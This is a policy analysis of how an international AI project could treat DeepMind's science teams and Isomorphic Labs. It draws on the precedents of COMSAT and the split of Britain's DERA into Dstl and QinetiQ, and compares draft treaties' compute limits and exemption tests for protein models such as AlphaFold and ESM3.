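That would change if Alphabet became the project's contractor. It would run the one general-purpose model that every drug company wanted to use, while owning one of those companies. It could give Isomorphic earlier access or better terms, much as the operating companies favoured Western Electric. The competition argument for a spin-off is therefore strongest under the contract route, even though that is also the route on which governments can most easily leave the science units alone.

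### Keeping AT&T from owning the satellites

The American government had already worried about AT&T's position in another new technology, satellite communications. In the early 1960s, according to Forethought, officials expected that if they did nothing, AT&T would gain a monopoly and serve only developed countries. The State Department also disliked having a company negotiate with foreign governments on a sensitive matter. Congress responded in 1962 by creating COMSAT, a company that later managed Intelsat's satellites.

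AT&T did not get a monopoly, but it kept a place in the business. Communications carriers, of which AT&T was by far the largest, received half of COMSAT's shares, and the public bought the other half. The carriers and the public each had six representatives on the 15-member board, and the US president appointed the other three directors. The share offering raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, and investors wanted more shares than were on offer.

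An international project could copy COMSAT's share structure. Alphabet might keep a minority stake in a spun-off science company, with too few directors to control it, and the company would still have its old parent's money and some of its goodwill. COMSAT's popular share offering also suggests that investors will back a company that a government has designed by law. However, COMSAT does not show what would happen to a working laboratory, because AT&T lost a business it had barely started to build.

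### Dividing a laboratory by sensitivity

Britain split a working research organisation, the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), in two, and the rule it used is the most useful thing planners could borrow. DERA carried out research, tested weapons and advised the Ministry of Defence on what to buy. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and DERA's managers wanted private capital and civilian customers to make up for the cuts.

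The ministry first planned to sell nearly all of DERA. American defence officials objected because they didn't want DERA's joint projects with foreign laboratories in private hands, according to *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The ministry dropped the plan in 1999. It then went through the agency division by division and kept about a quarter of the staff in a new government body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl. The rest went to a company named QinetiQ. The two separated in July 2001, after a three-month trial in which the ministry ran them as separate organisations.

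A minister later told Parliament that the rule was to keep work in government if it couldn't easily move to the private sector, and to transfer the rest (Hansard, 2002). Dstl kept chemical and biological defence, high-level military analysis, sensitive electronics, and some electronic warfare research that involved other countries, according to *British Defense Researchers Privatize With Public Aims*, an account from the time by AFCEA, an American defence electronics association. It also kept senior experts to manage joint projects with allies rather than do the research themselves. Some of this work would have gone to QinetiQ if foreign partners hadn't been nervous. Work could therefore count as "sensitive" either because it was dangerous or because an ally had shared it in confidence.

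The paperwork was harder to divide than the staff. For years, defence companies had given DERA their technical secrets, often without a proper record, because they thought of it as part of the ministry. QinetiQ was about to become their competitor, so officials classified some 148,000 records by origin. QinetiQ could have what DERA had invented itself if the division concerned was moving to QinetiQ. Most material from international projects went to Dstl. QinetiQ could keep a company's secrets only if it needed them for continuing work for the ministry.

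The National Audit Office found that this went beyond what the law required and that nobody had sued. But officials did most of the work in about eight months, many of the descriptions were too vague to check, and the companies saw the lists only afterwards. Molas-Gallart and Tang use the dispute in *Ownership matters* to question the common view that defence firms and their government customers have closely aligned interests. Isomorphic's partners would have similar worries about confidential data if a rival drug company bought it.

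The same rule would require sorting the work of DeepMind's science teams before choosing who should own it. The project, or a public laboratory under its supervision, might keep any model that was dangerous in itself and any tool that contained Gemini. A buyer could have the rest, which might well be most of the work. The teams would then be partly absorbed and partly spun off, which seems more sensible than trying to decide whether "DeepMind's science" as a whole is safe.

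The rule suits software less well than it suited Porton Down, the site where Dstl works on chemical and biological defence. A government can keep a building and everything in it, but a single protein model may be useful for both vaccines and toxins, and it cannot be divided between the government and a buyer. Planners would have to keep the whole model back or let the buyer have it with restrictions on its use. Engineers who leave with the harmless models will also remember how they built the others.

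It is hard to say how splitting DERA affected British research. In its *Twenty-Fourth Report* of 2008, the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee concluded that privatisation had kept the business viable. QinetiQ's revenue had grown by 48% between 2003 and 2007, and by then it earned over 40% of its income in the United States. The committee could not yet tell whether the ministry was getting cheaper contracts or better services. It examined finances rather than research, and nobody has studied the effect on DERA's research as Watzinger and Schnitzer did for Bell. At most, the figures show that the larger, less sensitive part of a state laboratory could support itself commercially.

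### Computing power and impatient owners

A unit that left Alphabet would lose easy access to Google's computers, and few buyers could offer as much computing power. Staying inside a frontier lab doesn't guarantee computing power either, because the lab always has other uses for its chips. Rives thought a new company was the right place to train larger protein models, which suggests that he didn't expect Meta to pay for them.

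Planners could include a supply of computing in the sale. QinetiQ had five years before it had to compete for the ministry's research, and it later signed a 25-year contract to run the ministry's test ranges. A science unit might similarly leave with five years of computing at a fixed price. During those years it would still depend on Google, or on the project if that supplied the chips, and afterwards it would have to pay the same price as everyone else.

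The National Audit Office concluded from the sale of part of QinetiQ that a government should settle a company's main contract before it picks a buyer. The ministry chose the private equity firm Carlyle before it had agreed the terms of the 25-year contract. Once Carlyle was the only bidder left, it negotiated £55 million off the value of the business, of which £30 million related to that contract. A protein-modelling company's main contract would be the one for chips, and nobody could sensibly value the company without it.

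Investors might also want their money back too soon. The private equity firms the ministry met all wanted to exit within three to five years, and Carlyle sold its last shares in February 2007, four years after it bought them. A new medicine often takes more than ten years to develop. Bell's successors kept producing important patents, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were still enormous companies with steady income from telephone calls, and a newly independent protein team has no comparable income.

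The ministry protected itself by selling only 37.5% of QinetiQ in 2003, including a small share for managers and staff, and keeping the rest. This proved wise because the company's equity rose from £125 million to £1.3 billion by its stock market listing in 2006. But the ten most senior managers had invested about £540,000 in total and held shares worth £107 million. The Public Accounts Committee cites an estimate that taxpayers could have received £90 million more from the privatisation. A safety project would have to justify making a few executives this rich.

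Strict rules on buyers could lower the sale price. When Britain's Ministry of Defence sold a stake in QinetiQ, it refused to consider defence manufacturers, because QinetiQ would be advising it on their products, and it received only one acceptable bid. If governments ruled out frontier labs, their large investors and the cloud companies, they would lose many of the buyers rich enough to train large protein models.

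A charity has no impatient shareholders and is more likely to publish the models. But a charity like Biohub relies on its founders' money, and they can change their minds, as Meta did in 2023. A government that wanted research to continue for decades might ask for an endowment, a fund the unit would own and no donor could take back.

### Safety staff and the next owner

A frontier lab employs people who test its models for misuse and protect them from theft. A company that starts with a dozen scientists will struggle to do the same, especially if its investors want a product. This is an inference from the company's size, and it matters more if the models are more dangerous.

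Britain kept the specialists in government. Dstl still works on chemical and biological defence and now has about 4,800 staff, according to *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, a government article for its 25th anniversary. An international project could keep a much smaller group of biologists to test a spun-off unit's models before release. These biologists could serve several companies, which would be cheaper than having each company hire its own. The project would also have its own experts, which the 1946 planners said a controlling body needs.

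The experts should not work for the company they are judging. QinetiQ continued to advise the ministry on equipment while also trying to sell it equipment. The ministry's Compliance Regime required the company to declare each conflict of interest and keep its advising and selling teams apart, with separate computers and files. If that wasn't enough and the ministry had no other source of independent advice, it could make QinetiQ withdraw its bid. The Public Accounts Committee thought the system would need careful watching, because a ban on QinetiQ manufacturing defence equipment was due to end in April 2008 and conflicts could then multiply. If a science unit's sale agreement bans general AI work, the ban should have no end date, because otherwise the new owner could wait for it to expire.

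The last worry is that a respectable buyer will later sell the unit to one that isn't. The ministry dealt with this through a special share in QinetiQ, which let it veto any contract or transaction that would give someone unacceptable influence over the company, against Britain's defence interests. AFCEA describes the share as a way to stop another firm or a foreign buyer from taking control. An international project could ask for a similar share, in addition to any power that governments already have to review sales. Its members would first have to agree on who held it. Britain had only its own interests to consider, while a dozen governments might each prefer a buyer from their own country.

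A special share also wouldn't let a government control where scientists work. EvolutionaryScale's scientists moved to Biohub by joining its staff, and a government that can veto a company's sale can't stop people from resigning and taking jobs elsewhere. A veto also doesn't help once a model's weights are public, because an unwelcome buyer can download them for free. A special share would give governments real control over Isomorphic, whose models are secret and whose drug candidates belong to the company, but very little over the team at Biohub.

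## The case for exempting the science units

Selling a science unit means finding a buyer, pricing its computing and then watching what the buyer does. Governments could avoid all of that by exempting the unit.

The best reason to exempt the science units is that the danger the monopoly is meant to prevent comes from general systems. Planners fear a model that can write software, make plans and carry them out, and especially one that can do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. A version of AlphaFold ten times larger would presumably just predict protein structures more accurately. If a protein model could help someone design a toxin, that would be a reason for rules on biology, which should apply to a university as much as to Alphabet.

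Even people who want to stop general AI altogether would exempt some scientific AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, think that AI much smarter than people could well drive humanity extinct. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose halting its development worldwide, possibly for decades. Yet their draft agreement permits and encourages research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis and new materials, provided that it doesn't advance general abilities. If they see no need to stop drug design, an international project that intends to build general AI itself would struggle to justify doing so.

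An exemption should also make a treaty easier to sign. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry. Drug companies and patient groups would have good reason to fight a treaty that shut down protein research, but much less if the treaty exempted it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 included a similar offer. Its preamble affirms that the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all members, and 191 parties have joined. But promises about peaceful use are not always kept. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

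Exemption is also the easiest choice to reverse. Forethought wants an international project to avoid locking in major decisions where it can. A government that exempts Isomorphic can still absorb it or force a sale five years later, but if it breaks the company up, it can't easily bring the scientists back together.

All of this depends on how the exemption is worded, and the existing drafts would treat the same protein model very differently.

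### What the drafts would allow

Most of the drafts limit training compute, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times looser than one of 10²⁴.

In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for MAGIC, which they would lower as algorithms improved. Cloud companies would have to block larger runs by their customers. The plan promises to spare narrow AI, but no clause exempts a narrow model that exceeds the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues count it as an advantage that a compute limit applies to every type of AI design, including the diffusion models behind many image generators. AlphaFold 3 also uses diffusion, to predict the positions of atoms in molecules. Hausenloy and colleagues probably assumed that narrow models would stay small, which was reasonable in 2023.

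Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷, but a developer outside the project could train a larger model if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. A protein model should pass that test easily. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include these approvals or changes to the limit, so the United States could apparently decide both with its majority of the votes. A British science unit that wanted to exceed the limit would then in effect need approval from the US government.

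Access to chips could matter more than the limit. Forethought lists the right to buy the newest chips among the benefits of membership, so a science unit in a country that stayed out might be allowed to train a model but lack the chips to do so. Isomorphic's research office in Lausanne would have this problem if Switzerland, which is not among the proposed founders, did not join.

MIRI's draft is the strictest and the most detailed. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first disclose all its training code and data to the coalition's technical body. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ is illegal. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

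The technical body may make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other work that its director-general considers safe. An exception can permit a supervised run above 10²⁴, or make approval the default for a smaller one. But a science unit would have no right to an exception, and either the United States or China could veto one. A model for designing drugs would probably count as medical technology. A model of all known proteins is a less clear case, because most of them come from microbes and have no medical use yet.

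Two other conditions of approval would burden a science unit. Runs above 10²² may use only training methods on an approved list, so a protein team that invented a better method would have to wait for the technical body to add it. AlphaFold 2 succeeded largely because its designers invented a new kind of network. The developer's government must also give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. The technical body passes everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues include rules to protect commercial secrets, but Isomorphic's most valuable secret could still end up with two governments whose countries' drug companies compete with it.

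Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, separates narrow models from general ones in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025) by rating systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence. He gives AlphaFold as an example of strong intelligence without strong generality. Under his proposal, developers would need no permission to train a system that is strong in only one of the three, though national authorities could ask for evidence of safety before anyone deployed it. He would ban every model above 10²⁷ FLOP, including narrow ones, until governments agreed to lift the cap.

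Aguirre also proposes a "safe harbor" for narrow AI, which would limit companies' liability but would not give them permission to train a model. Under his plan, companies that build highly general, capable and autonomous systems would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the companies had been careful. A company could ask an agency or accredited auditor to certify its system as narrow, and would then pay only for harm that was its fault. A protein model of today's size might not need to be certified as narrow, because Aguirre offers the same protection to any model below a compute limit, which he would set at no more than a tenth of the cap.

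*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, bases its limits more on what systems can do. It would stop AI from becoming superhuman at general tasks, which shouldn't affect a model that beats people at one task. It would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. In an online discussion of the plan, a co-author explained that this ban covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation rather than from a programmer. A reader replied that nearly all useful AI today fits that description. AlphaFold is also a found system, and protein teams often train a new model partly on structures that an older model predicted. On a strict reading, the ban would cover this practice, although ControlAI probably didn't intend it to.

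### Three protein models under four rules

None of these plans would delete existing protein models, so the practical question is whether a science unit could train a similar one after the treaty took effect.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At full speed, those cores could have performed about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Chips usually run at less than half their top speed in training, so 3 × 10²¹ is a reasonable estimate. AlphaFold 3 took about 20 days on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which gives roughly 4 × 10²² operations by the same method and at most 1.4 × 10²³. EvolutionaryScale reported using slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of ESM3.

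| Model a unit wants to train | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought | Scher and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without approval | Allowed |
| Same size as AlphaFold 3 | 4 × 10²² | Allowed | Allowed | Needs American and Chinese approval | Allowed |
| Same size as ESM3 | Just over 10²⁴ | Banned | Allowed | Banned without an exception | Allowed |
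| Ten times the size of ESM3 | Just over 10²⁵ | Banned | Allowed | Banned without an exception | Allowed, but registered in the United States |

A protein model the size of ESM3 would thus be illegal under MAGIC but need no permission under Forethought's treaty. Both groups based their limits on their views about chatbots, not proteins. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because it is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 language model, and they wanted a safety margin below the level at which they expect danger. Forethought wants to protect one project's lead at the frontier, so it can ignore much smaller models.

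ESM3 is so close to 10²⁴ that the counting method could also matter. Scher and colleagues count large searches for the best training settings, which involve training many trial versions. Four full-size trials of AlphaFold 2 might together exceed 10²² and require approval, even though the final model alone would not. Aguirre leaves out trials that a person has looked at and discarded, but he includes the computing another AI used to produce training data. ESM3 learned partly from predicted structures, so its total would be higher under his method, though still far below 10²⁷.

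### Who keeps the computers

A science unit could lose its private computers even if it had permission to train models. Under MIRI's draft, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them under monitoring.

The owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them properly, while the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be very burdensome, because companies already rent computers in distant data centres. That reasoning works for a unit that already uses Google's cloud, but not for a drug company that bought its own machines to keep confidential data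 on site.

Even after the chips were moved, the technical body could slow the connections between them to restrict training, which needs faster connections than running a finished model does. This would let a chatbot company keep serving its customers but could stop a protein team from training anything. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

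Small laboratories would do better. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a university group could train a model the size of AlphaFold 2 on its own chips in a few days without telling anyone. A model the size of AlphaFold 3 would take about a month and require approval.

Keep the Future Human has a looser hardware rule, which would apply to tightly connected clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly a thousand H100s. The owner could keep such a cluster on its own premises, but the chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. Whoever controls the governor could therefore halt a protein model's training by withholding permission.

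An exemption for science has to cover hardware as well as training. It should also set a deadline for inspectors to respond, because a start-up that waits two months for a permit still has to pay for its staff and idle chips.

### Four ways to draw the line

Treaty drafters could decide which models to exempt based on how much compute they use, what data they are trained on, what they can do, or who trains them.

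Limits on compute are popular because inspectors can estimate compute before training starts and large computing clusters are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2024 article from the legal think tank LawAI, says that performance generally rises with compute but sometimes leaps unexpectedly.

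The trouble is that compute measures a model's size and reveals nothing about its subject. A limit that begins by sparing most science may not go on doing so. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection after three years of this, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²². A model like AlphaFold 3 would then be at the limit without having grown at all. (Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms partly to prevent this.)

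LawAI, commenting on a draft report on AI policy in California, concedes that compute limits can become obsolete and need updating. But it points out that governments in every field set thresholds on continuous quantities and still manage to regulate. This is a good defence of using compute to decide which training runs to examine more closely. Inspectors would still need another test to decide which of those runs to allow.

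Training data looks like a natural test for deciding which science models to exempt. A model trained only on amino-acid sequences and protein structures has had no chance to learn programming or persuasion. A treaty could therefore allow very large training runs on biological data while restricting runs that include ordinary text and computer code. None of the drafts from MAGIC, Forethought and MIRI uses data as its main test, although MIRI's would require developers to disclose their training data before any run above 10²² FLOP.

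Useful scientific data includes a lot of text, such as biologists' descriptions of what proteins do, so a science unit with an honest reason to add millions of documents would look much like a company disguising general AI work. A dishonest developer could also declare one dataset and train on another.

Supporters could answer that inspectors can check for false declarations. MIRI's draft would let inspectors rerun a declared computing job and compare the results, so they could repeat a small part of the training to see whether the declared data produced the same model. A treaty could also cap the share of ordinary text in the training data. The cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but a unit that needed more text could ask for individual approval.

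The planners' actual concern is **capability**. Forethought's test of whether a model can automate AI research measures this, as do Aguirre's ratings. A capability test would exempt a huge model that only folds proteins but cover a small one that writes excellent AI code. But the most reliable way to find out what a model can do is to train it, and by then a dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it.

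This objection is weaker for many scientific models than for chatbots. If a model can produce only atomic coordinates, an inspector can read its design before training and be fairly sure that it won't write software. The inspector would find it harder to be sure about a model that accepts written instructions or produces text.

Definitions are another problem. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games, as strongly general. His definition of generality includes performing tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for and learning new ones. Scientists can use some protein language models trained only on sequences to predict a protein's structure or the effects of a mutation. AlphaFold is clearly narrow by Aguirre's account, but a lawyer could dispute whether ESM3, a protein language model, is narrow.

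**The organisation** is the easiest thing to identify. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that regulation of frontier AI should often focus on the developer instead of individual models. The rules might apply once a company's annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. Some risks come from what a developer does between training runs, such as how it handles secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff. The paper is about regulation in general, but a treaty could use the same idea to restrict companies that build general AI and exempt Biohub.

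A list of exempt organisations would soon be out of date, because teams move, as EvolutionaryScale's did, and an exempt company could start hiring general AI engineers. The spending trigger partly solves this, because a company that spent enough would come under the rules even if it was on the list. But the trigger works badly for a science unit with a rich parent company. If regulators added up all of Alphabet's spending, Isomorphic would count as part of a giant AI developer. If they counted each subsidiary separately, Alphabet could avoid the trigger by dividing its work among several.

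A workable exemption would probably combine these tests. Suppose Biohub wanted to train a model ten times larger than ESM3. The amount of compute would trigger a review, and inspectors would check the data and confirm that the model could produce only sequences and structures. They would then have to approve it within a fixed time. Alphabet could get approval for the same model on the same evidence, but might also have to accept a resident auditor, because it would have more engineers who knew how to build other kinds of AI. This would require more inspectors than a simple compute limit, but far fewer people than running the science units from inside the project.

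### Isomorphic and the teams inside DeepMind

Isomorphic would be fairly easy to exempt. It is already a separate company, so governments could give it a permit with conditions and withdraw the permit if it broke them. The conditions could bar it from training general-purpose models and require it to report any staff who arrived from Google's Gemini teams. Unless Alphabet sold Isomorphic, it would still have a motive to disguise general-purpose AI work as Isomorphic's research. The exemption would therefore require good auditors for as long as the monopoly lasted.

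DeepMind's science teams are not a separate company, so Google would have to hold their permit. A permit that covered everything Google did would also cover Gemini. To write a narrower one, officials would need to list the people, models, code and computers that belonged to the science teams, as Britain's defence ministry did when it divided DERA. Some engineers work on both science and general-purpose models, and much of the software that spreads training across thousands of chips is useful for either.

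If the international project took over the rest of DeepMind, this split would be unavoidable. Alphabet would keep the science teams but have to put them somewhere else. Isomorphic is the obvious place, although scientists who are used to publishing might not want to work for a drug company. Alphabet could also set up a new research subsidiary, which would involve much of the same work as a spin-off, except for finding a new owner.

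If the project hired DeepMind as a contractor, governments could exempt individual training runs rather than divide the company. Google would apply for an exemption when it wanted to train a protein model above the limit, and nobody would have to decide which employees counted as scientists. Under most of the drafts, a model the size of AlphaFold 3 wouldn't need one.

The inspectors would then be working in the same building as people training the world's most capable general model. Scher and colleagues want to be able to place American and Chinese auditors in organisations that used to do AI research, and in projects that are hard to tell apart from forbidden work. DeepMind's science teams could meet both descriptions, so a team in London might be officially exempt and still have auditors from two foreign governments in its office.

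Alphabet could make the science teams easier to separate by moving them into a subsidiary before any treaty took effect. Governments would then have to check that it hadn't also moved some of its best Gemini engineers. The exemption could cover only staff who had worked mainly on science for at least a year before negotiations began, and everyone else would have to apply individually.

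## Whether a science unit can work without the general-purpose model

A permit to train protein models would be of little use to scientists who did most of their work with Gemini. Spinning off a science unit and exempting it both depend on the unit being able to do its science without the general-purpose model. Whether it can depends on which systems it uses. Some specialised models can run without any other AI. Others belong to a larger system in which an agent, a program that chooses its own next steps, might decide what they work on. Some scientific tools are a general-purpose model with extra software around it.

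### A model that runs alone

AlphaFold 3 runs without a general-purpose model. A user enters the molecules, such as a protein's amino-acid sequence and the chemical structure of a possible drug, and the software searches databases for related proteins. It then builds a grid with a cell for every pair of building blocks in the molecules. Each cell stores what the model has inferred about the pair's relative positions. A network named the Pairformer revises the grid many times to make the cells consistent. For example, if block A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart. Language models work on sequences instead of grids (Air Street Press, *From move 37 to drug design*).

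In the last step, diffusion, another network starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them a little at a time until they form a structure that fits the grid. It can repeat this from several random starts, and the software ranks the results by confidence.

AlphaFold 3 doesn't use Gemini, so it would make the same predictions if access to Gemini ended. DeepMind made the model weights available for academic research in 2024, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. A university with a copy could keep using it whatever happened to Google. AlphaGenome, DeepMind's model of how changes in DNA affect gene activity, doesn't need a language model either.

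A science unit could still build a successor without a general-purpose model, but it would take longer, because engineers now use such models to write and check code. *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026) lists four open alternatives that roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of how proteins bind small molecules. One of them, Boltz-2, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the drug company Recursion, neither of which is a frontier lab.

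### Several models and something to direct them

IsoDDE, Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine, can work from just the amino-acid sequence of the protein a team wants to affect. It can look for pockets where a small molecule might bind, predict how a particular molecule would sit in one, and estimate how tightly it would bind. Isomorphic Labs says the engine also includes generative models that propose new molecules. Designers can then choose which candidates to make and test.

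Isomorphic Labs (2026) gives the example of cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. For 15 years researchers believed it had one main place for a drug to bind. Recent experiments found another, which stays hidden until a molecule binds there. IsoDDE located both places from the protein's sequence alone, although the experimenters had already published their results.

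Something has to decide which molecules to try. There are at least 10⁴⁰ possible drug-like molecules, according to Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview with Max Jaderberg, *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need far longer than the age of the universe. Jaderberg, who is now president of Isomorphic Labs, stressed the importance of agents that learn to search this space, but he was describing an aim. The company's February 2026 announcement of IsoDDE mentions neither agents nor Gemini, and it describes human design teams using the engine every day.

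If Isomorphic builds such agents, their design will determine how much the company depends on a general-purpose model. Sequoia Capital compares the search to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go but learned nothing else. An agent that learned only chemistry would be another specialised model that Isomorphic could keep. An agent that read research papers, chose a disease and wrote its own instructions to the engine would probably be a version of Gemini or Claude. If Isomorphic lost access to that agent, the engine would still make predictions. Chemists would go back to planning the searches themselves and would get through fewer ideas, but no drug programme would have to stop.

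### A general-purpose model put to work on science

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, would stop working at once without Gemini. It searches for better algorithms by a kind of artificial evolution. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that runs and scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve then prompts Gemini to modify some of the best programs so far. A fast version of Gemini suggests many changes, and a more powerful version suggests better ones. The evaluator scores the new programs, a database stores them, and the cycle repeats.

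AlphaEvolve's evaluator makes up for its language model's unreliability. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, says in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that some hallucinations from an earlier version turned out to be brilliant new ideas. The evaluator separates these from the bad ones. Relying on an evaluator also limits AlphaEvolve to problems where a computer can score the answer.

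According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), researchers tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969.

Without Gemini, a science unit would keep the algorithms it had already found and the evaluators it had written, but it would have no model to propose new programs. It could look for a substitute. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matches or beats the results Google published for AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. The system also performs well for its cost with open-weight models, whose weights are public. A unit that switched would probably lose some quality but keep most of the method.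 Under a monopoly, though, nobody outside the project could train a new open-weight model at the frontier, so the substitute would fall further behind each year.

Other science tools built on general-purpose models would be harder to replace, because they have no simple evaluator to catch a weaker model's mistakes. DeepMind's AI co-scientist uses several copies of Gemini to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind applies the company's general-purpose technology to the life sciences. If either company lost its general-purpose model, it would also lose the science product built on it.

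Anthropic is building a science business around Claude. In April 2026 it paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, most of whom had done computational biology at the drug company Genentech, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs Anthropic's life-sciences division, says he wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude. Anthropic has also launched Claude Science, a workbench for biology and drug discovery. A spin-off could take the biologists, their software and their customers, but it would have to pay for access to Claude from whoever owned it.

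### When a science tool speeds up AI research

AlphaEvolve also improves Google's AI. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one kernel (a small program that a chip runs over and over) in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%. Based on these figures, that kernel probably took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve sped up another common kernel by as much as 32.5%. Kernel work that took experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

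Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had become a core part of Google's infrastructure, and that engineers regularly used it to help design the company's next generation of AI chips. All of these figures come from Google. The gains are modest, since a 1% saving on a hundred-day training run is one day, but Google can add each improvement to the last.

Such a tool would struggle to get an exemption under a treaty that based exemptions on whether a system can automate AI research. ControlAI's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would cover it. The test in Forethought's draft is whether a model can automate *much* of AI research, so Google could argue that speeding up kernels isn't enough. An inspector would still have good reason to refuse the exemption, because AlphaEvolve gets better whenever Gemini does.

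The inspector also could not approve AlphaEvolve for science while forbidding its use for AI research, because the user decides what it works on by writing the evaluator that scores its output. DeepMind says that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. A biologist with access could use it to improve a language model's training code within the same week as using it for biology.

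Checking each evaluator would help, but some scientific requests look just like AI research. Schrödinger, a company that makes software for drug and materials design, used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a large transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Since both companies wanted a neural network to train faster, an inspector who allowed only Schrödinger's request would have to be confident that the resulting method wouldn't also speed up chatbot training.

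AlphaEvolve also makes it harder to say which specialised models are independent of the general-purpose model. Google's DeepConsensus corrects errors in DNA sequencing and needs no language model to run, but researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve it, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. If Google lost Gemini, DeepConsensus would keep that improvement, but researchers would have to find further improvements themselves.

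### The end of the AlphaFold team

DeepMind has been moving some of its scientists to projects built around Gemini. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had broken up its AlphaFold team, and DeepMind confirmed the moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Over the previous year it had reassigned most of the original authors, some to Gemini projects, some to work on enzymes, nuclear fusion or genomics, and others to Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

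John Jumper led the AlphaFold team and shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis. Earlier in 2026, he and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, had joined an internal Google group that was trying to improve the company's AI for writing code. In June Jumper announced that he was going to Anthropic, and Adler and a third colleague, Alexander Pritzel, are following him. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, writes that Jumper had become interested in language models as tools for science. Kahn, who has interviewed him many times, guesses that he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, but Jumper hadn't given a reason.

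Kohli told the *Financial Times* that for nine years DeepMind had organised its science around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. The lab is now also building Gemini-powered systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

This may mean less than it seems to. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, and AlphaFold's database and prediction server are still online. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won in 2020, wasn't surprised that the lab had moved on from a problem it had largely solved. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same. Enzyme design and genomics are also specialised subjects, so some of the team may have moved from one narrow problem to another. Kahn reports that DeepMind still has a large science team, though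 he senses that science has become less of a priority there.

The break-up of the AlphaFold team is therefore weak evidence about whether protein models need Gemini, but it would make the team harder to spin off. A government could give a buyer the code, the weights and the name today, but it would have to gather the people from several DeepMind projects, Isomorphic and Anthropic. As scientists spend more years on Gemini-powered tools, fewer of them will have jobs that could continue without Gemini.

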